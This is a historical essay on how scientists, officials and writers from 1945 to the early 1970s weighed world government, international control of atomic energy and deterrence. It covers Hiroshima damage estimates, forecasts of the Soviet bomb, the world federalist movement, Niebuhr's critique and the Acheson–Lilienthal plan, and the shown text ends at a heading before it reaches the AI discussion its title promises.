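# World Government or Deterrence: How the Early Nuclear Age Reasoned About the Bomb, and What the AI Debate Takes From It

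## The bomb in 1945 and the answers people gave

Between 1945 and the early 1970s, scientists, philosophers, soldiers and officials, most of them American or British, argued about how the world could live with nuclear weapons. Just after the war, many of them thought the world could not live with the weapons for long while rival states kept their own armies, and they called for a single authority above those states. Others expected fear of retaliation to keep the peace, though it took them more than ten years to explain how. Writers on artificial intelligence have since returned to the dispute for guidance on a technology that may also upset the balance between great powers.

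### What one aircraft could do

At 8:15 a.m. on 6 August 1945, an American bomber dropped one atomic bomb on Hiroshima. Blast and fire burned out 4.4 square miles of the city and left 70,000 to 80,000 people dead or missing. Three days later, a second bomb devastated 1.8 square miles of Nagasaki, where hills sheltered part of the city, and killed 35,000 to 40,000 people. The US Strategic Bombing Survey, a government team that inspected the ruins, reported these figures in *The Effects of Atomic Bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki* (1946), which the Atomic Archive reproduces. The Survey's summary report on the Pacific war, which followed in July 1946, gives a lower figure for the Hiroshima dead, 60,000 to 70,000. Later estimates are well above both.

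Conventional bombing had already caused destruction on this scale. The fire raid on Tokyo on the night of 9 March 1945 destroyed nearly 16 square miles and killed about as many people as the Hiroshima bomb, but it took hundreds of aircraft. The Survey's analysts calculated that to match the Hiroshima bomb with conventional weapons, the air force would have needed 220 B-29s, its largest bombers, carrying 2,100 tons of incendiary, explosive and fragmentation bombs. Matching the Nagasaki bomb would have taken 125. An atomic attack needed only one aircraft, which also made defence harder. Shooting down nine bombers in ten would have broken any conventional bombing campaign, but if the bombers carried atomic bombs, the defenders would still have lost a city for every aircraft that got through.

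The same investigators recorded the bomb's limits. Hiroshima's large factories, which produced about three-quarters of its industrial output, stood on the edge of the city. They mostly escaped damage and could have been running again within 30 days. Through trains crossed the city two days after the attack. At Nagasaki some 400 people were in tunnel shelters, and those away from the entrances came out unhurt, even in shelters almost directly under the explosion. The investigators therefore recommended shelters, scattered industry and evacuation plans for American cities, but they judged that "no defensive measures alone can long protect us".

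People who knew the programme also expected bigger bombs. In his April 1945 *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the weapon, estimated the force of each bomb at 5,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT and thought that 100,000 might eventually be possible. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, expected that within ten years a bomb weighing less than a ton could destroy more than ten square miles of a city. They reckoned that an enemy could already pick out a hundred blocks of five square miles each whose loss would stagger the United States. If governments reached no agreement, the only protection they could find was to disperse the people and factories of the great cities across the country, which they admitted would be extremely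 difficult.

Governments accepted the point about defence within months. On 15 November 1945 President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King, jointly declared that there could be "no adequate military defense" against the new weapons and that no single nation could have a monopoly of them. The Truman Library has the full text of the declaration.

### How long the monopoly would last

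The American monopoly began on 16 July 1945, with the first test in New Mexico. Few people who knew the subject thought it would be permanent, because the underlying physics was no secret. Franck and colleagues pointed out that Russian scientists had understood the basic facts by 1940. Three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published the *Smyth Report* (1945), an outline of the wartime project by the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth. In a message to Congress on 3 October (also at the Truman Library), Truman reported that scientists agreed almost unanimously that the essential theory was already "widely known".

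Other countries lacked the necessary industry: uranium mines, plants to separate the rare explosive form of the metal or to make plutonium, and the engineering of a bomb that an aircraft could carry. Estimates of how long the Soviet Union would need to build all this varied widely. Henry Stimson (1945), in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, estimated four to twenty years. His successor Robert Patterson, in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*, attributed the same range to the scientists, industrialists and officers closest to the work. He concluded that the monopoly would not outlast twenty years.

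The historian Michael Gordin collected the individual forecasts in *How Long Until Armageddon?* Within three months of 1945, Groves predicted first about ten years, then five to twenty, then fifteen to twenty. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress it would take six years. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz worked through the needs of several countries in 1946 and estimated five years. The chemist Irving Langmuir, who had visited the Soviet Union in 1945, thought it might take three, according to Time's *World War III Preview*.

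Much of the disagreement came from what each forecaster knew. Physicists had met their Soviet colleagues before the war and rated them highly. Groves, an engineer, thought the industrial effort would be too much for a ruined economy. He was also confident because the United States and its partners secretly controlled 97 per cent of the world's known uranium through a joint purchasing body. Franck and colleagues had already doubted that such a monopoly could last, since a country with a fifth of the world's land probably had large deposits of its own. Gordin concludes that Groves had correctly identified the obstacles. A shortage of uranium and a weak industrial base did slow the Soviet project, but Groves had not allowed for a ruler who could force a whole economy to overcome them.

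The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. A year earlier the CIA had given mid-1953 as the probable date, which fits historian Vince Houghton's conclusion that the bomb came in half the time American intelligence had predicted. Gordin adds that forecasters seldom specified what they were forecasting. "Five years" could mean the time to a working reactor, a first test, a stockpile, or a force able to reach American cities. The difference matters because one successful test did not give the Soviet Union the means to destroy the United States.

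### The terms of the argument

*Deterrence* means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect unacceptable retaliation. A government is deterred if it refrains from attacking its enemy's capital because it expects to lose its own in return.

*World government* means an authority above states that has a monopoly on major weapons and the power to enforce its law. According to Inkstick, four scientists at a Manhattan Project site in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, proposed in late 1945 that all nations hand over to such a government the power to declare war and keep armies.

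*International control* is a narrower arrangement, in which an international body owns or inspects atomic materials and plants while states remain sovereign. Franck and colleagues sketched an early version in which resident inspectors at the mines would make sure that no country received enough uranium ore to produce explosives. An American committee drew up a fuller scheme in its *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. International control could also come close to world government. According to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, when the financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the United Nations in June 1946, he wanted an authority with the power to punish violators and no veto to protect them.

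People often confuse preventive war with pre-emption. A state starts a *preventive war* because it expects a rival to become more dangerous over the coming years. An American attack on the Soviet Union in 1947, to stop it from ever building a bomb, would have been a preventive war. A state launches a *pre-emptive strike* because it believes the other side will attack within hours or days, as when a commander sends off his bombers on a report that enemy crews are loading theirs.

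A *first strike* is an opening nuclear attack meant to destroy the other side's ability to retaliate, for instance by bombing every airfield its atomic bombers could use. The term covers any attack with this aim, whatever the motive, so a preventive war and a pre-emptive strike can both take this form. A state has *second-strike capability* if its forces can survive a first strike and still do unacceptable damage in return, for instance because it has scattered and guarded its bombers so well that enough will remain. The Bombing Survey's investigators described this idea without naming it in June 1946, when their report urged dispersal, concealment, protection and constant readiness so that no series of blows could cripple the power to strike back.

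### Could two such states coexist?

Nearly everyone in the debate accepted the facts above. They disagreed about whether two hostile states could coexist indefinitely once the monopoly ended and each could destroy the other's cities.

The answer depends heavily on the word "indefinitely". If the chance of atomic war is only 1 per cent every year, the chance of getting through a century without one is 0.99 to the hundredth power, or about 37 per cent. Someone could therefore expect peace next year and the year after, and still answer no.

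In June 1945, before anyone had exploded an atomic bomb, Franck and colleagues rejected the proposal that the United States should build so many weapons that nobody would dare attack it. They argued that more bombs would not protect the country from a surprise attack. A rival who feared falling behind would have more reason to strike suddenly, especially if he suspected the Americans of aggressive plans. He could hide bombs in American cities beforehand and set them off together. The Americans would have to retaliate by air against a population spread over a vast territory, and even a successful reply would hardly make up for tens of millions of dead. They concluded that protection could come only from "the political organization of the world".

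On this view states had to lose the means of atomic war, but people disagreed about how. Some, including contributors to the scientists' 1946 book *One World or None*, hoped that shared danger would persuade nations to give up part of their sovereignty. Others thought that the Soviet Union would never agree and that the United States should impose a settlement, by threat or by preventive war if necessary. Only the United States could do this, and only while its monopoly lasted, so the time available depended on forecasts of when the Soviets would have a bomb. Stimson, who wanted a direct agreement with Moscow, thought it mattered less whether the Russians needed four years or twenty than whether they would be willing partners when they succeeded. He feared that negotiating with the bomb "rather ostentatiously on our hip" would drive them to work harder.

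International control was meant to keep the question from arising, since neither state would have bombs. Truman, Attlee and King proposed a United Nations commission to work towards it, but in the same declaration they conceded that no system of safeguards could by itself guarantee against a nation bent on aggression, and that the only complete protection was to prevent war. Anyone who thought that sovereign states would always fight could read this as an admission that control would not be enough. The offer also had little settled policy behind it. That autumn Vannevar Bush, the government's leading scientific adviser, called the international side "in a thoroughly chaotic condition", according to a history at OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office.

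Those who answered yes relied on retaliation. Bernard Brodie, a naval strategist at Yale, argued in 1946 that an aggressor would hold back even if he only thought retaliation likely. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Brodie and the Bomb* (2013) reprints the passage. The Survey's investigators likewise valued atomic bombs chiefly as threats that would restrain an aggressor, just as aggressors had been restrained from using poison gas. Stimson had considered the same precedent. He accepted that caution had kept gas out of the war, but he believed the bomb was too revolutionary for governments to rely on the same caution.

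Part of this quarrel was over whether a country could still hit back after a surprise attack. Analysts could study that, because it depended on how many bombers the country had, where it kept them and how much warning they would get. It was harder to settle how a frightened government would behave. Franck and colleagues thought that a government might strike out of fear, while Brodie thought fear would make it wait.

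Groves took a more comfortable view in his April memorandum, writing that peace would be much safer if the United States kept its lead. This might work for some years, but it did not address a situation in which two states could each destroy the other.

### The order of events

The idea that fear of retaliation might prevent war is older than Hiroshima, as the Franck Report shows. But strategists worked out the theory of deterrence mostly between 1951 and 1960, and the phrase "mutually assured destruction" came later still, so the scientists of 1945 had no such theory to weigh against world government. The movement for world government had passed its peak before 1950. For most of the time it was active, only one country had atomic bombs, and the balance between nuclear powers that its members feared did not yet exist.

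By the end of 1953, both the United States and the Soviet Union had hydrogen bombs, which get much of their energy from fusing light atoms. The philosopher Bertrand Russell's 1955 manifesto against nuclear war, which Albert Einstein endorsed, cited estimates that such a bomb could be 2,500 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima (National WWII Museum, *Standing against "Universal Death"*).

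| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 July 1945 | The United States tests the first atomic bomb |
| 6 and 9 August 1945 | American bombers destroy much of Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| March 1946 | *One World or None* and the Acheson–Lilienthal Report appear |
| June 1946 | Baruch presents the American plan for international control; Brodie's *The Absolute Weapon* appears the same year |
| June 1948 – May 1949 | The Soviet Union blockades West Berlin |
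| 29 August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb |
| June 1950 | The Korean War begins |
| October 1952 | Britain tests its first atomic bomb |
| November 1952 | The United States explodes its first hydrogen device; a Soviet test follows in August 1953 |
| January 1954 | Secretary of State John Foster Dulles announces massive retaliation, the policy of answering aggression with nuclear attack at places and by means of America's choosing |
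| March 1954 | Fallout from the American Castle Bravo test reaches a Japanese fishing crew |
| April 1954 | Albert Wohlstetter and colleagues at RAND, a research institute working for the US Air Force, report on the vulnerability of American bomber bases |
| 9 July 1955 | Russell releases the Russell–Einstein Manifesto |
| October 1957 | The Soviet Union launches Sputnik, the first artificial satellite |
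| January 1959 | Wohlstetter publishes "The Delicate Balance of Terror" |
| 1960 | The economist Thomas Schelling publishes *The Strategy of Conflict* |
| October 1962 | The United States and the Soviet Union confront each other over Soviet missiles in Cuba |
| August 1963 | The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain sign the Partial Test Ban Treaty |
| October 1964 | China tests its first atomic bomb |
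| July 1968 | The Non-Proliferation Treaty opens for signature |
| May 1972 | The United States and the Soviet Union sign the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and a first agreement limiting offensive missiles |

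## World government by consent, 1945–1950

Many of those who called for a single authority after Hiroshima wanted nations to create it by agreement, and believed they had ruled out every other way of avoiding atomic war. Albert Einstein made the case in a November 1945 article for the Atlantic Monthly, which the broadcaster Raymond Swing ghost-wrote, according to TIME's *Einstein on Politics*. The text in Green's anthology *Albert Einstein* (2003) reads, "As long as there are sovereign nations possessing great power, war is inevitable." Einstein did not claim to know when war would come. He thought the bomb had only made an old danger more urgent.

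### The argument by elimination

The reasoning has four premises:

1. Sovereign states with their own armies sooner or later fight one another.
2. An atomic war would destroy civilization, or so much of it that no aim could justify the loss.
3. Defences, treaties and fear of retaliation may delay such a war but will not prevent it indefinitely.
4. An authority with a monopoly of major weapons could prevent it, and nothing else could.

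If all four hold, people must either create such an authority or expect to lose their civilization.

Emery Reves, a Hungarian-born publicist, defended the first premise at length in *The Anatomy of Peace*, a 1945 best-seller that Einstein recommended to his readers. Reves argued that groups fight when they are in contact and each is sovereign. Feudal lords and city-states fought until kingdoms took away their power to make war, and then the kingdoms fought each other. Yoder, in *The United World Federalists*, quotes the diagnosis: "The fundamental problem of peace is the problem of sovereignty." On this account, the quarrel between capitalism and communism mattered little. Einstein agreed, writing in 1947 that the United States and Russia would be rivals even if both were capitalist, or communist, or monarchist.

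Sovereign states have often fought, but this history does not establish the premise that every pair of armed rivals must. A common government does not remove the danger either. The American federation, which the movement took as its model, fought a war against its own seceding states. Einstein accepted this in his second article titled *Atomic War or Peace* (1947), where he denied members of a world government any right to secede and named civil war among the risks.

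Einstein became more pessimistic on the second premise. In 1945 he thought an atomic war might kill two-thirds of humanity but would leave enough books and thinking people to start again. Two years later he expected little civilization to survive. *One World or None* (1946) was an attempt to make the danger concrete. The Federation of American Scientists put together the inexpensive paperback, according to Teaching Social Studies' *Einstein's Postwar Campaign to Save the World from Nuclear Destruction*. In it, the physicist Philip Morrison, who had inspected Hiroshima, described what a single bomb would do to Manhattan. No country yet had enough bombs to bring down civilization, so this premise was a forecast about later arsenals. The argument did not depend on civilization collapsing, since the loss of two-thirds of humanity would be reason enough to act.

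The third premise required ruling out several alternatives. Another chapter of *One World or None*, by the radar physicist Louis Ridenour, was titled "There Is No Defense". In a 1947 open letter to the United Nations General Assembly, which Green also reprints, Einstein argued that no government will give more than lip service to a treaty limiting weapons it considers vital to its security. The Oak Ridge scientists who proposed that nations surrender their armies had similar doubts about the United Nations. They wrote to 154 prominent people, most of them American or British, and more than 100 replied. Inkstick quotes the scientists' conclusion that no confederation could bring lasting peace, and their demand that a law binding every state replace the great powers' veto.

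Fear of retaliation was the alternative to world government that was hardest to dismiss. In a private letter of November 1945, Einstein wrote that fear of future wars works "both as a deterrent and as driving toward preventative warfare". By 1947 he thought that the United States must keep making bombs to deter an atomic attack once another country had them, though he wanted it to promise never to use them first. He accepted deterrence as a stopgap but expected it to fail, because leaders with no authority above them have to plan for war, and each side's preparations frighten the other. This argument explains why arsenals grow, but it does not rule deterrence out, because it does not show that a government facing certain retaliation would start a war anyway.

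In the same letter, Einstein complained that his fellow physicists opposed secret armament but avoided the conclusion that only a world government should have military power. He also thought that such a government would come in any case. If nations did not agree to it, the victor of another war would impose it and would have to keep humanity permanently militarized to maintain it.

Norman Cousins, editor of the Saturday Review of Literature, took this reasoning to a wider public. His editorial "Modern Man Is Obsolete", published less than two weeks after Hiroshima, argued that national sovereignty no longer protected anyone and had to give way. Cord Meyer, a Marine veteran who had lost an eye on Guam, raised a domestic concern in *Peace or Anarchy* (1947). He argued that a country permanently ready for atomic war would have to put military goals above economic ones and centralise power, until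 it resembled the totalitarian states it was arming against.

### How much government

People who accepted the argument still disagreed about how much power the new authority would need.

| Design | Powers | Representation | Armed force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein, 1945 | Military matters, and intervention where a minority oppresses a majority | One American, one Briton and one Russian draft the constitution; smaller nations may then join | The three powers hand over all their military strength, and the United States the secret of the bomb |
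| Einstein, 1947 | Security only, with some economic powers if experience shows the need | Voters in each country elect delegates by secret ballot | Members pool their forces, keep only local police, and station troops outside their home countries |
| United World Federalists, 1947 | Only what the prevention of war requires; nations keep the rest | A weighted formula in place of one vote for each state | A world police force; nations keep enough for internal order |
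| Chicago draft, 1948 | Peace, boundaries, taxes, money and credit, trade, migration | One delegate for every million people; the delegates elect a president and a council of 99 | World forces under a separate Chamber of Guardians |

Five American groups merged at a meeting in North Carolina in February 1947 to form the United World Federalists, and Meyer became president. He reasoned that the world was too divided for a unitary state, but that a federation could hold power in one field and leave each nation its own economy and culture. The federalists also wanted world law to bind individuals. If a minister ordered a secret bomb factory, a world court could try the minister, and the world government would not have to make war on the whole country.

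A committee at the University of Chicago wanted a world government that would do more than keep order. Robert Hutchins, the head of the university, and Giuseppe Antonio Borgese, an Italian émigré who taught literature there, led the committee from late 1945. Its *Preliminary Draft of a World Constitution* (1948) declared earth, water, air and energy the common property of mankind. Hutchins and Borgese believed that peace could not last without justice. They thought an authority that only kept order would in practice defend the existing distribution of land and wealth against everyone with a grievance, including the peoples of the European colonies.

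That was a real difficulty for the minimal plan, but each added power gave somebody another reason to refuse. Americans who could imagine a world police force were unlikely to accept a world legislature that could tax them and control immigration. The allocation of seats was another obstacle, because one delegate per million people would have given the United States roughly 6 per cent of the votes in the Chicago assembly and the Soviet Union roughly 7. Each would have given up its army to a body in which the other nations could easily outvote it.

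Einstein's designs show how hard it was to decide how far a world government's powers should extend. In 1945 he wanted it to intervene in Argentina and Spain, where he thought minority rule was creating the kind of instability that leads to war. He conceded that a minority also ruled the Soviet Union, but exempted it, arguing that conditions there did not threaten peace. The exemption makes sense as a way of getting Moscow to sign, but it is hard to defend on the merits. In the 1947 article he dropped the power to intervene and limited the world government to security.

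### The Soviet refusal

In 1945 Einstein suggested that the Soviet Union write the first draft of the world government's constitution, to ease its distrust of the United States, which was keeping the bomb secret. By 1947 the Soviet Union had rejected the American plan for international control, and Einstein thought it objected on principle. He thought the Soviet leaders believed they could not preserve their social system, and with it their own power, under any authority above the state.

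Einstein proposed to form a partial world government without the Soviet Union. He wanted it to include at least two-thirds of the world's major industrial and economic areas, keep no military secrets, admit Russian observers to every session, and remain open to Russia on equal terms. He expected the Soviet leaders to join once they saw that they could not stop it. History News Network's *Albert Einstein's letters on how to deal with the USSR* reports that in a 1948 letter he preferred to let them find that they would gain nothing from aggression and would benefit from membership. Bertrand Russell took a harder line, and Blitz's *Non-Absolute Pacifism* traces the two men's disagreement in 1947 and their reconciliation by 1955.

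Einstein insisted that the partial government must never act as an alliance against the rest of the world, and admitted that he saw "great peril" in the plan. But Soviet planners would have had to judge that government by its forces. They would have faced most of the world's industry, pooled armies and the only atomic bombs, under a government they had refused to join. Open sessions might have eased their suspicion, but the balance of power would have looked much the same as under a hostile coalition.

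In *Doctor Einstein's Mistaken Notions* (1948), Sergei Vavilov, president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, and three colleagues answered Einstein by arguing that a world state would serve American business in its search for markets and domination. They said that the Soviet people had fought off foreign intervention and that sovereignty protected them from it. The essay first appeared in a Moscow magazine in 1947. The Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, which Einstein and Leo Szilard had founded to warn the public about nuclear weapons, reprinted it with Einstein's reply. Einstein granted much of their criticism of capitalism but thought it beside the point. He noted that they condemned anarchy in economic life but defended it between states, where it now threatened everyone's survival.

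Einstein wanted to know what would prevent war, while the Soviet scientists were concerned about who would control the body that prevented it. They had reason to be concerned. Yoder reports that the editor of the Christian Century, an American Protestant magazine, pointed out in 1948 that the United States commanded many more votes in the General Assembly than the communist countries did. If the Soviet Union gave up its veto, a majority might one day vote to legitimize an atomic attack on it. Some Americans feared instead that the Soviet Union would dominate a world government. Yoder also reports that Sumner Welles, a former under-secretary of state, warned in 1946 against joining a "World Union of Soviet Socialist Republics".

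Communist governments did not want their publics to hear the idea either. Einstein sent a message to a congress of intellectuals in Poland in August 1948. The text the Poles issued left out his call for a supranational organization with sole authority over atomic weapons, according to the Gisborne Herald's *Einstein Questions Warsaw Report* (1948).

### Niebuhr's objection

Reinhold Niebuhr, a Protestant theologian who wrote widely on foreign policy, thought the plan would have been unsound even with a more cooperative government in Moscow. He first attacked it in "The Myth of World Government", a March 1946 essay for *The Nation*. Lovin's *Grand Illusions and Modest Proposal* quotes the essay's central claim, that every human community had "a long history of organic cohesion" before anyone deliberately reshaped it. Niebuhr also observed that much of the enthusiasm for world government was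 openly anti-Russian.

Niebuhr developed the objection in "The Illusion of World Government", which Foreign Affairs published in April 1949. In the first of its two main parts, he denied that people can create a government by an act of will. The federalists thought nations could become a community by meeting and signing a contract, and they cited the American convention of 1787. But the Americans of 1787 already had a union, which they wanted to make "more perfect". They had fought a war together, and most of them shared a language and a legal tradition, so their constitution gave better institutions to a community that already existed.

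Niebuhr's second argument was that a government can do little to hold a divided community together. Most people obey the law most of the time because they think it roughly just and regard it as their own, so a small police force can deal with the minority who disobey. Where large groups reject the law, a government has to let them defy it or rule them by force. On a world scale, ruling by force would mean either tyranny or war.

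Niebuhr then looked for forces that might already bind the world together. Nations depended on one another economically, but the huge gap in wealth between the United States and everyone else also bred resentment. Many people felt some moral duty to all human beings, but this feeling was too vague to settle what justice required in a particular dispute. That left fear of atomic destruction, on which the federalists relied most. But fear of Soviet bombs also gave Americans a reason to want bombs of their own. Niebuhr replied to the federalists that peoples have often united because they feared a common enemy, but that history offers no case of peoples forming a community because they feared each other.

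Several American historians took a similar view. Arthur Schlesinger Jr. thought that American unity owed less to the Constitution than to the Civil War. Harold Bradley argued that any federation needs a sense of community, which the Americans of the 1780s had and the world of the 1940s almost entirely lacked.

### Whether law can come first

The federalists answered that Niebuhr had misunderstood what government is for. Alan Cranston, who followed Meyer as their president, told critics in 1950 that people set up governments because they have to live together and find it hard to do so peacefully, and that friends hardly need one. Chester Bowles, a former governor of Connecticut, said more sharply that world government was meant to keep Russia and America apart, not to bring them together. On this view, a government confined to security needs much less shared feeling than an ordinary state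 because it requires much less of its members.

They also doubted that there was time for a community to grow first. Einstein warned in 1945 that while nations took small steps towards world government, the United States would keep the secret of the bomb and the others would continue to fear it. The political scientist Frederick Schuman argued against gradual steps by borrowing Lloyd George's remark that nothing is more dangerous than to leap a chasm in two jumps.

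The federalists are right that institutions can help to form a community, and Niebuhr's account understates this. In 1951, only six years after a war between them, France, West Germany and four neighbours agreed to put their coal and steel under a common authority, which contributed a good deal to their later habits of cooperation. But the six countries also had a common adversary to the east and American troops among them, roughly the conditions in which Niebuhr would have expected them to cooperate.

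His objection is strongest on enforcement. Bowles's limited government could have done its ordinary work with little affection between Russians and Americans, but it would have needed a great deal of obedience if it found a hidden bomb factory in the Urals or Nevada. The plan to arrest individuals has the same problem, because somebody has to let the officers in. If the local government and most of the population refuse, the world government must either back down or fight a great power. Disarmament would have made such a fight smaller, at least at first. But both powers would have had to disarm beforehand, each trusting that the other had hidden nothing, and Bowles could not explain how that trust would begin.

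### From necessary to possible

TIME's *ATOMIC AGE* (1947) describes a meeting of Einstein's Emergency Committee at Princeton that summer. Harold Urey, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist who had worked on the bomb, expected no progress in the negotiations on atomic control. He thought the Soviet Union would have a stockpile of bombs within eight years, and that war would then be inevitable. The scientists called for a supranational government and said that "nothing less is realistic". TIME's reporter noted that their discussion of the politics went no further than Einstein's estimate of how many people might die.

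Yoder finds that federalists had long argued that their plan had to be possible because every other option seemed closed. This conclusion does not follow. If civilization can survive only under a world government, then either there will be a world government or civilization will not survive, but the premise does not establish which. To conclude that people can build a world government, one must also show that the obstacles can be overcome. Niebuhr made this complaint in 1949, when he wrote that arguments for world government relied on the desirability of world order as proof that it was attainable.

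A more careful federalist could reply that nations might surrender their armies to survive, even if they would never do so for prosperity. Einstein hoped in 1945 that the menace of the bomb would frighten the human race into putting its affairs in order. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but it is hard to reconcile with his reason for distrusting deterrence, which was that fear also drives governments towards preventive war. If so, fear was not a reliable way to bring them under a common government either.

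Einstein at least tried to fill the gap with his plan for a partial government, though he thought that reason alone would not be enough and that the cause would need "the force and zeal of a religion". A survey by Columbia University researchers found strong support for international organization among editors, scholars and church leaders who knew foreign affairs, but only 11 per cent of them thought that nations could achieve an international sovereign within five years, and Urey's forecast left only about eight.

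### Support and collapse

In the summer of 1945, American peace groups were unusually united in support of the United Nations Charter, which the Senate approved by 89 votes to 2. The bomb ended that unity. By April 1946, Fagley, in *World Government vs. World Community*, described the groups as divided again. Those that wanted a world government were reinvigorated, while those that had worked for the United Nations as the attainable next step were dismayed.

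The federalists had considerable public support over the next three years. Yoder collects most of the figures. In a 1946 Gallup poll, 52 per cent of Americans favoured abolishing national armed forces and leaving an international police force to keep the peace, while 24 per cent were opposed. In a 1948 Roper poll, 63 per cent favoured an American initiative to turn the United Nations into a federation. By then sixteen state legislatures had passed resolutions in favour, and that autumn Connecticut voters approved the federalists' position by 130,548 to 11,467. Membership of the United World Federalists grew from about 18,000 at the merger to 45,000 in 1949, in 720 local chapters.

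In June 1949, members of Congress introduced resolutions that would have made it a goal of American foreign policy to develop the United Nations into a world federation. Twenty-two senators and more than a hundred representatives, close to a quarter of each chamber, sponsored them. Neither chamber adopted them.

These figures measure approval of an idea, but few people had yet considered what it would require. Resolutions of this kind set no date and gave up no powers. Only 65 candidates for Congress answered a federalist questionnaire in 1946, when several hundred seats were at stake, and 53 of them approved of world federation. Even at 45,000, the members amounted to about one American in 3,300. The clearest evidence comes from Virginia, where the Senate reconsidered an earlier endorsement and explained that world government appeared to "entail the surrender of national sovereignty", which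 the federalists had proposed all along.

The mood in America turned against the federalists after the Soviet atomic test and the outbreak of the Korean War. In 1950, veterans' and patriotic societies told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the United World Federalists were subversive. State legislatures withdrew their resolutions one after another. In 1952 the Senate Appropriations Committee approved a ban on funds for any organization that promoted world government or world citizenship. The federalists responded by stressing their loyalty, and Cranston said that they barred communists from membership. Meyer had left in 1951 for a government post, which turned out to be at the CIA.

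Yoder blames this defensiveness for much of the decline. In his view the leaders never quite believed their own case, and when nationalists attacked them they became one more anti-communist organization. Cousins later said that the movement had been strongest "when its message was purest". A bolder defence might well have kept more members, but it could not have made the Soviet government willing to sign. The order of events also suggests that the decline had more than one cause. The organization still had about 40,000 members in 1951, two years after the Soviet test, and shrank to 17,000 by 1956, after the war in Korea and the accusations of disloyalty had begun.

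By then the programme had changed too. At its first assembly the organization had dissociated itself from anyone who wanted to exclude the Soviet Union or would welcome its refusal to join. This was aimed at the journalist Clarence Streit's plan for a union of the Atlantic democracies, which Schuman thought more likely to cause a war than to prevent one. But in 1951 the assembly endorsed a partial federation if the Soviet Union could not or would not take part.

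## The plan for international control, 1946

The American government was preparing a narrower proposal than the federalists', asking nations to give up their uranium rather than their armies. In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study safeguards, and it appointed five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and development agency, chaired the group. The others were Robert Oppenheimer, wartime director of the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, and three industrial executives. After seven weeks they delivered the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) examines the report for its modern lessons.

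### Why inspectors could not do the job alone

Most people who had thought about control imagined that nations would promise not to build bombs and that international inspectors would check on them. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously rejected this approach. A country needs much the same mines and plants for atomic power as for bombs, so an inspector who found one would still have to work out what its owners meant to do with the product.

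Inspection would take a great many people. One estimate was 300 inspectors for a single diffusion plant, which separates the explosive form of uranium. They would have to read the meters, question people of every rank, and keep track of where scientists worked. The consultants doubted that able people would want such a job. They also thought that inspectors who did no research of their own would soon fall behind the engineers they were watching, and could not search effectively for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. Each nation would also see its rivals building plants that could be converted to make bombs, and its suspicions would give it a reason to start a secret project.

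The consultants proposed changing what the law prohibited. An international Atomic Development Authority would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the refineries, separation plants and large reactors, and do all research on atomic explosives. Anyone else who opened a uranium mine would be breaking the law, whatever they planned to do with the ore. The consultants called this a "red light" because other governments would not have to wait for proof of bad intentions.

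Uranium made such a monopoly practical. It is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, and a country needs uranium to make an explosive from thorium. Rich deposits occur only under special geological conditions, which limited the area to watch. Barnard and colleagues believed that nobody would be able to maintain fusion on earth for the foreseeable future. The United States exploded a fusion device in 1952, but the device needed a fission bomb to set it off, so control of uranium would have covered hydrogen bombs as well.

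Nations and private firms could carry out the safer activities under licence. They could use radioactive tracers in medicine, run small research reactors, and eventually generate power from "denatured" fuel. This was uranium or plutonium mixed with another isotope of the same element, which made it unsuitable for bombs. Ordinary chemistry could not remove the added isotope. The Authority would make this fuel in its own reactors, which would generate about as much power as its licensees produced. If the Authority suspected a hidden plant, it might ask a body such as the International Court to request access.

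### How much warning the plan would give

The consultants did not expect guards to be able to defend a plant against the country around it. In a chapter of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* reprinted by the Atomic Archive, they wrote that a United Nations guard could be little more than a token. They relied instead on where the plants were and on how long it would take to make bombs from seized material. The Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among the nations, so that if one government seized those on its territory, others would still have similar ones. It would also keep its stocks small and mostly in forms unsuitable for bombs.

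Anyone who wanted to use a denatured stock in a weapon first had to purify it. In a statement of 9 April 1946, included in a State Department press release on *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), twelve Manhattan Project scientists estimated how long that would take. Their figures and the consultants' give a range of warning times.

| Starting point | Estimated time to usable weapons |
|---|---|
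| A country with industry, scientists and uranium, but no plants | Five years in the example Acheson's committee used, or perhaps four with the information America would release during the talks |
| Fuel diverted from one licensed power reactor | Two or three years, for a small number of bombs |
| Denatured material, with no plant to purify it | One to three years, for a significant number |
| Seizure of an international plant | A year or more, for enough bombs to influence a war |
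| Denatured material, with a secret purification plant ready to run | Some months |

Suppose a government seizes the plants on its territory in January and needs twelve months to make a useful number of bombs. If other governments take over their own plants the same day, they will have bombs at about the same time. If they argue for three months first, the aggressor will have a monopoly for three months. The other governments could also use the year to attack the seized plants with conventional forces. The plan therefore depended on a quick response, and partly on deterrence, because an aggressor would know that its enemies could soon have bombs too.

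If the aggressor has already secretly built a purification plant and needs only four months, countries that start on the day of the seizure and need a year will be eight months behind. The twelve scientists warned against counting on denaturing for a year's delay without reasonable assurance that no such plant existed. To get that assurance, the Authority would have to search for hidden plants, a task the consultants had thought too hard for inspectors alone. They expected it to be easier for an Authority that ran such plants itself and knew, for instance, how much electricity they consumed. They also thought that nobody could hide a whole programme, from mine to bomb, large enough to be a threat. They admitted that some risk would remain, and asked whether it was so large that the world should accept national atomic armament instead.

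### What Baruch changed

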